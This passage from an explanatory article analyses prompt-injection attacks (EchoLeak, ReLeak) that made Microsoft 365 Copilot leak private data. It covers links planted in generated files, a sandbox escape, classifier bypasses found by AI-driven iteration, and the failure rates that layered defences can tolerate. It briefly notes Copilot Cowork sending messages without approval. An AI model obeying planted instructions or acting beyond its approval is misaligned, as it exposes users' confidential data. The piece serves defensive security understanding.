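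The document attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in the company's online storage, which Copilot could not do in its early days. The attacker's email made Copilot put private data into a link inside such a file. When Microsoft's servers processed the new file in the background, they contacted the address in the link. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file, so a guardrail that monitored only the chat would have missed the leak. Slack's link previews leaked data in much the same way in 2024.

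In the program attack, Cato escaped the sandbox in which Copilot runs code and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft had promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. It first scored the flaw at 7.4 and later raised the score to 8.6. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) tells developers to note that a documented block did not hold. Customers can build their own agents with the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

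Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The slower fixes came roughly three months after Cato reported the flaws. Since Microsoft closed the routes separately, it probably made three specific repairs rather than introducing one rule for everything Copilot sends. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

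A more general rule could conceivably cover both the image and document routes. In both, the data left because a Microsoft computer contacted an address that Copilot had written. Microsoft could require every such address to pass the same check, whether a browser, Bing or the document software will contact it. OpenAI's index rule already works roughly like this in several parts of ChatGPT. Such a rule would not have helped with the sandbox, where the attacker's program could open its own connection.

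Cato's researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents that wrote test cases, studied how Copilot refused them and adjusted the next ones. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues needed a specially built search to attack defences this way. If a security company can now do it to a commercial product, a well-organised criminal group probably can too.

### What the Copilot cases say about layers

Every attack in EchoLeak and ReLeak had to pass the classifier, and the researchers got past it each time. Each attack then met whatever barrier protected its route. Microsoft added more routes as it let Copilot create files and run programs, and each needed its own barrier. Copilot Cowork is another example, since it sent messages to its own user without approval. An attacker needs only one route that works, so adding features can weaken a layered product even if no existing guardrail gets worse.

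The record doesn't prove that Copilot is less safe than its competitors. Researchers may study it more because so many companies have connected it to confidential documents. Varonis and Cato also sell security products and benefit from the attention. But Microsoft fixed all the flaws they reported, and researchers kept finding the same ways to get data out of other companies' products.

Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak. This is only partly reassuring, because customers would have had trouble noticing a theft. In ReLeak's image and document attacks, the last computer to handle the data belonged to Microsoft, so the victim's own network would have shown only ordinary traffic to Microsoft. Microsoft is in the best position to check its records for real attacks. Cato said on the day it published that it knew of no real attacks.

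### What failure rate is acceptable?

The Economist's comparison with Victorian bridge builders implies that developers should expect the model to fail, and should build in enough tolerance and redundancy that no single failure causes a disaster. Willison replied that 99 per cent is a failing grade in security.

The disagreement is partly about whether failures are independent. Redundancy multiplies a bridge's safety, much as the simple calculation for three guardrails suggests, because a flaw in one girder doesn't weaken the next and the load from traffic isn't aimed at the worst joint. An attacker looks for weaknesses, and can choose a trick that defeats several guardrails at once or work through them one by one, as Aim did.

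But agents also make honest mistakes, and The Economist's comparison with faults in iron fits these well, though it is a poor guide to theft. If an agent picks the wrong recipient once in a thousand emails and the user overlooks the mistake one time in ten, about one email in ten thousand will go to the wrong person. The rate will be higher if the names are so alike that they confuse both the agent and the user.

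Depending on scale, the same failure rate can look fine to one person and terrible to another. Suppose each user's agent reads one well-made malicious text a week and the attempts are independent.

| Attacks that succeed | Chance that a given user suffers a leak within a year | Expected leaks per year in a company of 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 520 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 52 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5 |

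At 0.1 per cent, most individual users would go years without trouble, while the company would lose data about once a week. One malicious text a week is a pessimistic guess for most people today, but may be low for a finance department that receives invoices from strangers. A vendor that looks only at the average user could reasonably accept a rate that the company's head of security could not.

Some security experts would not call a system secure at any of these rates. In August 2025, Willison quoted Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, as saying that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure" against these attacks. Models have since become much harder to fool, but ReLeak, more than a year later, is still consistent with Schneier's statement if "secure" means that attackers cannot succeed, rather than that they usually fail.

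OpenAI aims to limit what a fooled agent can do, which brings it somewhat closer to the critics' position. The acceptable failure rate then depends on what an attacker gains from each success. A bank can tolerate some fraudulent card payments because it can often reverse them and can afford to refund the rest, but no one can recall a medical record or a company's unpublished accounts once a stranger has read them.

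Different actions may therefore need different standards. For an agent that only saves draft replies for the user to send, a few successful injections per thousand attempts may be tolerable, as long as opening a draft doesn't load external content. An agent that can send any file to any address needs a rule that holds even when the model fails, and by Willison's standard, working 99 times in 100 is not enough.
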